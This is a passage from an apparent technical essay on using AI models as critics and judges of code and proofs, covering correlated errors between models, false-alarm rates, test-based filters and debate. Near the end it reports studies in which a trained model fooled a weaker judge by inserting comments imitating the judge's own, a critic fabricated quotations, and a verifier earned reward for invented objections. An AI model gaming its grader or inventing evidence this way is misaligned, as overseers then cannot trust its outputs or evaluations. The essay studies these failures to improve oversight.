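Students at different universities made the same mistakes, some of which came from gaps in their mathematics. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student left out the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification had caused any of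 these mistakes, because an earlier project had tested and corrected the specification.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers may make many similar mistakes, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does that, an author model that checks its own work before handing it over will have removed the flaws that models like it find easily, so a similar critic will receive mostly flaws that such models miss.

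The experiment used one small program, with versions of 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence assumption implied, not that it was useless.

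Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents from several vendors, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

Most of the faulty programs made a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different vendors made this mistake in different programming languages. When both programs in a pair were faulty, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same agent system and 55% of pairs written by different systems.

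Voting still reduced failures, from 387 in a million for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and voting removed its mistakes because no other program shared them. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times, while about two thirds of the groups never failed.

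The 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests made no errors on the million inputs, although four other Codex attempts did not reach that stage. Using a second developer's models can therefore be a safeguard if they happen not to share the mistake, but there is no way to know that in advance from a model's name.

### The same wrong answers from hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors among more than 350 models, mainly using answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random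 choice.

The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are chosen more often than others. Suppose that on every question 70% of all wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last. Two unrelated models would then give the same answer on 54% of the questions they both get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee make the same argument about inputs that are hard for every program. The 60% figure shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so because they resemble one another.

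Some pairs of models agree on errors more often than others. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than developer. Two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 points more often, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average made fewer errors but agreed on them about 13 points more often.

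Kim and colleagues then had some of the models judge the others' answers. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A critic that does this misses the errors it shares with the model it reviews. The judges also tended to underrate more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when they would have answered differently.

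Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this favouritism more closely. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. They had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

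Judges' preference for models similar to themselves remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score. Using a judge from another developer therefore does not remove the bias if the two models are similar. The researchers could not show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

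In a separate comparison of 130 models, they too found that errors grow more alike as models improve, even between developers.

### Nine judges worth two

The φ of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models were wrong about a third of the time, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula for a panel, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges.

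A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed little of that gap.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had been independent, they would have been right on practically all of them. Unanimity was still informative, because accuracy was only 63.1% when any judge disagreed.

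Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effective number of judges fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, and to 1.94 when Kohli instead asked the judges to reason before answering.

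The labels are a weakness of this test. People may reasonably disagree about whether "The shop closed at noon" implies that the shop was open at ten, and a judge that sides with a large minority of them counts as wrong. If all nine models read such sentences more strictly than most people do, their errors will be highly correlated even though none of them made a mistake in the usual sense. But Kohli found that the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance. Contested labels therefore can't explain most of the correlation.

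A later study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found shared errors even between judges of different designs. It compared three ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five scored essays, dialogues and other work against lists of criteria that people had already applied.

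Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' answers on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from each model's general tendency to give that answer on similar items. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated most of these errors.

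Those samples contain the errors that judges were most likely to share. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller, at 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the set of items. Human raters had disagreed with one another on most of the confident errors, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible.

As a result, a second opinion added little. In a simulation, a system that kept a decision model's confident answers and sent the doubtful ones to a language model saved money but beat the best single judge by at most a few percentage points.

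### Where the shared errors come from

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, so models from different developers can all learn the same error if it is common in public code or textbooks. This is the most obvious explanation for shared errors and the hardest to test, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can pass on errors more directly, and comparing models from different developers does not rule it out. Perplexity's Decider learned partly from an OpenAI model's labels, and a close relative of that model was one of the judges in the comparison. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models.

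Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that hard items make errors correlate, but it is uncertain how much of the correlation they explain. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In Kohli's main test, differences in difficulty explained about 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a sentence that is easy for people can be hard for every model. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input is hard if most of the programs fail on it, so inputs that language models fail on because of a peculiarity they all share would also count as hard.

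Judges can also share a convention that the people who set the standard did not use. On a set of essays by language learners, human raters gave 36% of the essays one of the top two levels, while no language model gave those levels to more than about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they could not separate this from a reluctance, shared by the models, to give top marks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a similar case in geometry. Four candidate programs agreed on the area of a shape, but the reference value was different and correct. The shape's outline crossed itself, so the area depends on whether a program repairs the outline before measuring it.

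These causes need different remedies. A second reviewer from a different developer may help with errors that come from one company's training. Writing the convention into the specification may help with the essays and the polygon, but neither change makes a hard bug easier to spot.

### Do these results carry over to finding flaws?

Nearly all of these measurements come from tasks where a model picks from a short list of answers. A critic reviewing a function has far more possible objections to choose from, so two critics have more ways to make different mistakes. Kohli acknowledges that correlations may differ in code review.

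The difference matters less for missed flaws. Two critics that both fail to mention a flaw have made the same error, whatever else they objected to. Kim and colleagues' 60% therefore has no counterpart here, and the relevant figure is φ, computed from how often both critics miss the same flaw.

In Song's experiment, mixing models found more planted errors than repeating one. A rough calculation from the overlap between Claude's and GPT-5.4's findings in the first run gives a φ of about 0.31, a little below Kohli's average of 0.39 and still far from independence. The experiment has weaknesses, so the exact value deserves little weight, but it comes from critics looking for flaws in open-ended work and is similar to the figures from multiple-choice tests. The coding agents' mistake about circles also suggests that models share errors, although those agents were writing programs, not reviewing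 them.

Repeated reviews by one model are probably much more alike than that. In Mahmud's hardware test, for example, taking the majority of five answers from GPT-5.4 produced as many false alarms as using one answer.

The finding that better models make more similar errors probably also applies to critics, but a pair of better critics can still miss far fewer bugs. Suppose critics improve until each misses only 5% of bugs, while φ rises from 0.39 to 0.6. Two of them together would miss 3.1% of bugs, compared with 10% before. But the second critic would reduce the miss rate by only 1.9 percentage points instead of 9.8, so it may no longer be worth its cost.

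Correlation between reviewers' errors is also harder to measure when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. Critics fail far more often than that, but a team that tests two good ones on 100 flawed functions may still see only a few misses from each, too few to estimate φ.

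### Shared misses and shared false alarms

Two critics can share misses, false alarms or both. Shared misses make their joint approval less reassuring, and shared false alarms make their joint objection weaker evidence of a flaw. A correlation that pools the two kinds of error doesn't show how much of each they share.

The table covers two of the neutral reviewers from the earlier example, each of which rejects 70% of flawed functions and 10% of sound ones. We again assume that 20% of functions have a bug, and apply the joint formula separately to flawed and sound functions, with a φ of either 0 or 0.39.

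| | Chance of a bug if both reject | Chance of a bug if both accept |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 64% | 7.7% |
| Two, independent | 92% | 2.7% |
| Two, sharing misses only | 93% | 5.0% |
| Two, sharing false alarms only | 73% | 2.6% |
| Two, sharing both | 76% | 4.8% |

A team that uses critics to decide what is safe to release should therefore worry mainly about shared misses. If it uses them to decide which work to send back, shared false alarms matter more.

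Correlated errors hardly matter for critics told to find flaws, because their agreement is such weak evidence even when they are independent. One objection from the instructed critic in the earlier example raises the chance of a bug only from 20% to 21%, and a second objection from an independent critic of the same kind raises it to 23%. It would take objections from 23 such critics, all independent, to match one objection from the neutral reviewer.

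Frequent agreement between critics like these is also not evidence that they noticed the same thing. When Shahriar and colleagues asked for violations, GPT 5.2 flagged 93.3% of the benign functions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 91.7%. Even if their errors overlapped as little as possible, both models must have flagged at least 85% of the benign functions.

Agreement on a particular flaw is better evidence than the critics' bare rejections, which were nearly worthless. Suppose each instructed critic names its most serious objection. On a flawed function, it names the real bug 60% of the time and an invented one 38% of the time. On a sound function, it invents one 90% of the time. If two critics work independently and choose among twenty equally likely inventions, they will name the same flaw on 37% of flawed functions but only 4% of sound ones. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about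 9 and raises the chance of a bug from 20% to 69%, which makes it more informative than one neutral reviewer.

That calculation assumes that critics' invented flaws are spread over many different complaints. If half of each critic's invented flaws were the same favourite complaint, such as a missing check for empty input, a match would raise the chance of a bug only to 32%. If two invented flaws matched 60% of the time, as wrong answers did on Helm, a match would leave the chance at 19%, slightly below where it started. Real critics' invented flaws probably match less often than that, since critics have more than three wrong answers to choose from, but the stock complaints in Llama's paper reviews show that invented flaws are not evenly spread either.

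Even when two critics agree on a detailed, technical objection, both may be wrong because they share a misconception. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to attack another's economic proofs, warns that a flawed lemma both models accept would go undetected. A shared false belief can also lead critics to reject correct work. For example, two critics that both thought the smallest circle around three points must pass through all of them would reject a correct launch program, point to the same line and give the same reason.

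## How to make a critic's report informative

Running the correct launch program on three suitable points would show that both critics were wrong to reject it. Other remedies change a critic's threshold, or help it tell flawed work from sound work, but do not make its errors less similar to those of other models. Few remedies fix every problem, so a team should find out what is wrong with its critic before fixing it.

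### Testing the critic on work of known quality

A team can measure how informative a critic's objections are by giving it some sound work and some flawed work and counting how often it objects to each. The two sets should differ only in the flaws. If the flawed functions were all long and the sound ones all short, a critic could score well by objecting to length. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen avoided this by pairing a correct and a buggy program for every task. A team can make similar pairs from its own records by taking the versions of a function from just before and just after a bug fix, although the later version may still contain other bugs.

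A test of the critic's false-alarm rate needs to use the same model, prompt and tools as daily use. GPT-4o's false alarms nearly tripled on one of Jin and Chen's collections when the prompt asked for more than a verdict, so a rate measured with one prompt doesn't reliably predict the rate with another.

The number of sound items matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose the critic rejects none of 30 sound functions. Its likelihood ratio then looks infinite, but a critic with a modest false-alarm rate could have had the same luck. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n sound items is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

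(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. The table uses the exact limit for a critic that catches 80% of flaws, when 20% of functions have a flaw.

| Sound items, no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio at that rate | Chance of a flaw after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.1 | 44% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 8.4 | 68% |
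| 100 | 3.0% | 27 | 87% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 81 | 95% |

One false alarm raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Claude Haiku's two false alarms on 114 sound hardware modules are therefore compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 5.5%, which would lower its likelihood ratio from 55 to about 18. The same arithmetic applies to approvals, so a critic that has caught every flaw in 30 flawed functions may still miss nearly one in ten.

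Testing can stop a team from choosing the wrong repair for a critic, though it doesn't improve the critic itself. A critic that rejects 98% of flawed functions and 60% of sound ones can tell them apart (d′ = 1.8) and mainly needs a higher threshold for rejection. GPT 5.2 could barely tell vulnerable functions from benign ones, so a higher threshold would only have made it approve both kinds more often. If a team runs two critics on the same items, it can also count the flaws that both miss.

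### Requiring a demonstration

Users can require a critic to support each objection with something that another person or a program can check, such as an input and the wrong result it produces, or a passage from the specification that the work contradicts. For the ratings function, "it crashes on an empty list" would meet this requirement, but "this may fail on unusual data" is too vague to check. If a check can't be run, perhaps because it needs a database that nobody has set up, the objection remains open, because the failed setup isn't evidence for or against it.

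Requiring a critic to demonstrate each objection with a failing test helps separate real flaws from false ones, since a critic can't produce a crash that doesn't happen. It also reduces the effect of errors the models share, because the result comes from running the code rather than from a model's judgment. But a team that discards every undemonstrated objection will miss more of the real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, such as a failure that occurs only when two customers save a rating at the same instant.

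Critics also seem to raise better objections when they can run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and execute code than when it saw only the changed lines. This suggests that the model got better at telling real issues from false ones, rather than just becoming more or less willing to object. Claude Code improved similarly on astrophysics papers once its instructions led it to run scripts.

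Jin and Chen turned the demand for a demonstration into an automatic filter. With their fullest prompt, a critic that rejects a program must also write a corrected one. If the objection is right, the correction should pass tests that the original fails. The filter therefore runs both programs on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four possible results:

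- Both programs pass and give the same outputs. The repair was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection.
- The original passes and the repair fails. The critic has broken a working program, so the filter overturns the rejection.
- The original fails and the repair passes. The rejection stands.
- Both fail. The filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and asks the critic to judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

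The table shows the rates on HumanEval before and after filtering. The filter ran on new reviews, so the starting rates differ somewhat from those given earlier for the same prompt.

| Model | False alarms | Missed bugs | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0% → 1.8% | 1.4 → 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 2.1 → 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% | 3.7 → 16 |
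| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% | 1.9 → 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% | 1.2 → 3.4 |

If 20% of programs had bugs, a rejection by Claude would have raised the chance of a bug to 35% before filtering and 74% after. Claude's d′ rose from about 2.2 to 3.2, so the filter made it better at distinguishing buggy programs from correct ones, not just more lenient. Most models missed slightly more bugs after filtering, because some buggy programs pass the available tests. On QuixBugs, a collection of 40 small programs with rather shallow tests, four of the five models each missed one more bug.

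These gains are larger than most teams could expect, because the filter had the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should pass by design. A developer with tests that good could run them on the original program and ignore the critic's verdict. The remaining false alarms probably came largely from GPT-4o's extra tests, some of which must have required behaviour that the correct program did not have. A team that relies on model-written tests should expect more false alarms of this kind. The filter also examines only the critic's rejections, so it cannot recover a bug that the critic missed.

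### Checking whether the objections are real

A second model can check a critic's objections to a proof that is written in ordinary prose and so can't be executed. Shao and colleagues added such a check to DeepSeekMath-V2 when they saw that their verifier could earn full marks for invented objections.

Experts had scored a random sample of model-written proofs for 17,503 contest problems. If the verifier's answer followed the required format, its reward for reviewing one of these proofs was

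1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This formula does not include the list of issues. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because its third line skips a step. A verifier that also gave the proof 0.5, but objected to the fifth line, which is correct, would still earn the full reward of 1.

Shao and colleagues then asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model to predict those grades. Its instructions give an analysis 0 if every alleged defect is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis earns 1 if all its objections hold up, its wording is accurate and its score fits the defects it found. Finally, they multiplied the verifier's old reward by this grade. For the proof with the skipped step, and assuming that the second model grades correctly, the rewards are:

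| Verifier's report | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the skipped step, scores the proof 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a defect, scores the proof 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong, scores the proof 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the new reward, a verifier that finds no defects scores higher by reporting none than by inventing one. But the second model is instructed to treat a report of no defects as reasonable even when the proof has obvious ones, and only the original part of the reward penalises missed errors.

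The improvement in the verifier's analyses, from 0.85 to 0.96, is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model that rated them also supplied the reward. The verifier may partly have learned to write analyses which that model rates highly. Shao and colleagues later relied more heavily on the second model's checks. They generated several analyses of each new proof, had the second model examine every analysis that reported a problem, and gave the proof a low score only if enough of those analyses were upheld by a majority vote. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no rate of agreement.

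A checker helps less when the critic has to make many objections. Take the instructed critic from the earlier example, which objects to 98% of flawed functions and 90% of sound ones. Suppose that it names the real bug in 80% of flawed functions, and that a checker confirms 90% of real objections and 10% of invented ones. If the critic makes one objection per function, a confirmed objection has a likelihood ratio of about 8 and raises the chance of a bug from 20% to 67%. If the critic must make ten, the checker will confirm at least one about 65% of the time even when all ten are invented. The likelihood ratio for at least one confirmed objection is then only 1.5, which raises the chance of a bug from 20% to 27%. A quota can therefore remove most of the benefit of a checker, even if the critic and checker share no misconceptions.

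### Hearing the other side

In a debate, a second model can answer each objection. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue in front of a human judge, where one model's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the matter by assessing that last statement, without studying everything about either place.

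The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. For a critic, this means that the author model's reply should dispose of groundless objections more often than real ones. In an earlier example, the critic's best objection looked serious for 60% of flawed functions and 15% of sound ones, a ratio of 4. Suppose the author model may now reply, and its reply disposes of two thirds of the groundless objections but only a tenth of the real ones. Serious objections then survive for 54% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones. The ratio rises to 10.8, and a surviving objection raises the chance of a bug to 73% instead of 50%. If the reply disposed of real and groundless objections equally often, the ratio would still be 4 and the reply would have added no information.

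In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by two debaters. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. These debaters could only select real pixels, whereas models that argue in words can also make up evidence.

Later experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared judges who heard only a solution's author defend it with judges who also heard a critic, which was free to agree with the author. In three of five pairings of models, the critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong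 answers, and its presence led the judge to do less of its own reasoning. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, so a single critique worked as well as a full debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker judge deciding its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own, and its accuracy eventually fell. In debate training, where the same model also played a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed there.

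One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, but its reward rose whenever the solver's fell. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to attack. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit its critiques to 150 words, because long ones won almost every time whether or not the solution was right. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. A user who requires quotations should therefore use software to check that they appear in the work.

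So debate can protect a judge even when the critic's objection alone provides almost no evidence. The result also means that prompting a critic to object only when it has good reason may not help much if training has rewarded it for winning.

People may benefit from debate more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technical subjects, such as whether 1970s policy had restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When only one copy argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy stayed at about half (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

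The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups this small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the other group's 48.8%. The rise within the debate group is firmer evidence, but that group also started lower and had more room to improve. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A team that plans to use a small, cheap model to judge between author and critic should test that model first.

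A simpler method than a debate is to ask a model for the strongest case that a function is sound, ask in a new conversation for the strongest case that it is flawed, and compare the two. If the model argues both with equal conviction and neither case contains anything checkable, the case against the function is only what the model writes when asked for one. If that case includes a crash that the other doesn't account for, the developer has evidence of a flaw. The comparison corrects for a one-sided prompt, much as a higher threshold would, but it can't reveal a flaw that the model misses in both conversations.

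Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, gives some indirect support. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that sustained argument from one side drew sycophantic answers two to three times as often as direct questions did. An author model that receives repeated objections is in a similar position and may concede for the same reason. The order of the arguments may also matter. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared a model given two opposing arguments at once with a model that had already answered and then received the second argument as a challenge, a design that a developer could copy. Giving a judge both cases together, and repeating the test with their order reversed, would guard against an advantage for whichever case comes last.

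### Deciding when to act on an objection

Even with a reliable estimate of the chance of a flaw, a developer still has to decide what to do about it. Let p be the chance that a function is flawed, A the cost of a false alarm (delaying a sound function) and M the cost of a miss (releasing a flawed one). Delaying the function has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, since the delay is wasted only if the function is sound. Releasing it has an expected cost of p × M. Delaying is therefore the cheaper choice when

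p × M > (1 − p) × A

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives

p / (1 − p) > A / M

The developer should act when the odds of a flaw exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. If a needless delay wastes one day and a released bug wastes five, the odds must exceed 0.2, or a probability of one in six.

At a base rate of 20%, the odds that a function is flawed are already 0.25, high enough that without a critic this developer should delay every function for a closer look. The critic is therefore useful mainly for its approvals. The table gives the expected number of days lost on 1,000 functions, 200 of them flawed, with each reviewer from the earlier example, assuming the developer uses a reviewer only when its report should change the decision.

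| Cost of a released bug | No critic | Neutral reviewer | Instructed critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 (release all) | 140 | 200 (ignore it, release all) |
| 5 days | 800 (delay all) | 380 | 740 |
| 15 days | 800 (delay all) | 800 (ignore it, delay all) | 780 |
| 50 days | 800 (delay all) | 800 (ignore it, delay all) | 800 (ignore it, delay all) |

The instructed critic is the better choice only in a narrow range, where bugs do enough damage to make the neutral reviewer's approval too risky to rely on, but not enough to rule out relying on the critic's. Even there, it saves just 20 days out of 800.

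OpenAI applied a similar rule to single comments. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their reviewer to post a comment only if its expected benefit exceeded the cost of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. If p is now the chance that the comment is right, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and A is the extra harm of a wrong one, the reviewer should post when p × S − V − (1 − p) × A is above zero. Rearranged, that is

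p > (V + A) / (S + A)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a wrong one wastes another 10. A bug that would waste an hour is worth mentioning if the probability that it is real is above 15/70, or 21%. A typo that would waste two minutes is never worth mentioning, because the threshold would be 15/12, which is greater than 1.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. Users can still adjust the threshold through the instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. For training, where an automatic checker grades code that a model is learning to write, Trębacz and colleagues preferred to catch more bugs and accept more false alarms, because no developer has to read them and a missed error may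 teach the model to repeat it.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes Codex had written by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures suggest the comments were useful, but they do not measure precision, because an author can also change correct code to satisfy a reviewer.

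Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. When Trębacz and colleagues cut the computation available for reviewing, the reviewer's ability to find known bugs fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. They suspect model-written code may be harder to check. Shared blind spots could also explain the difference, and no choice of threshold would remove them.
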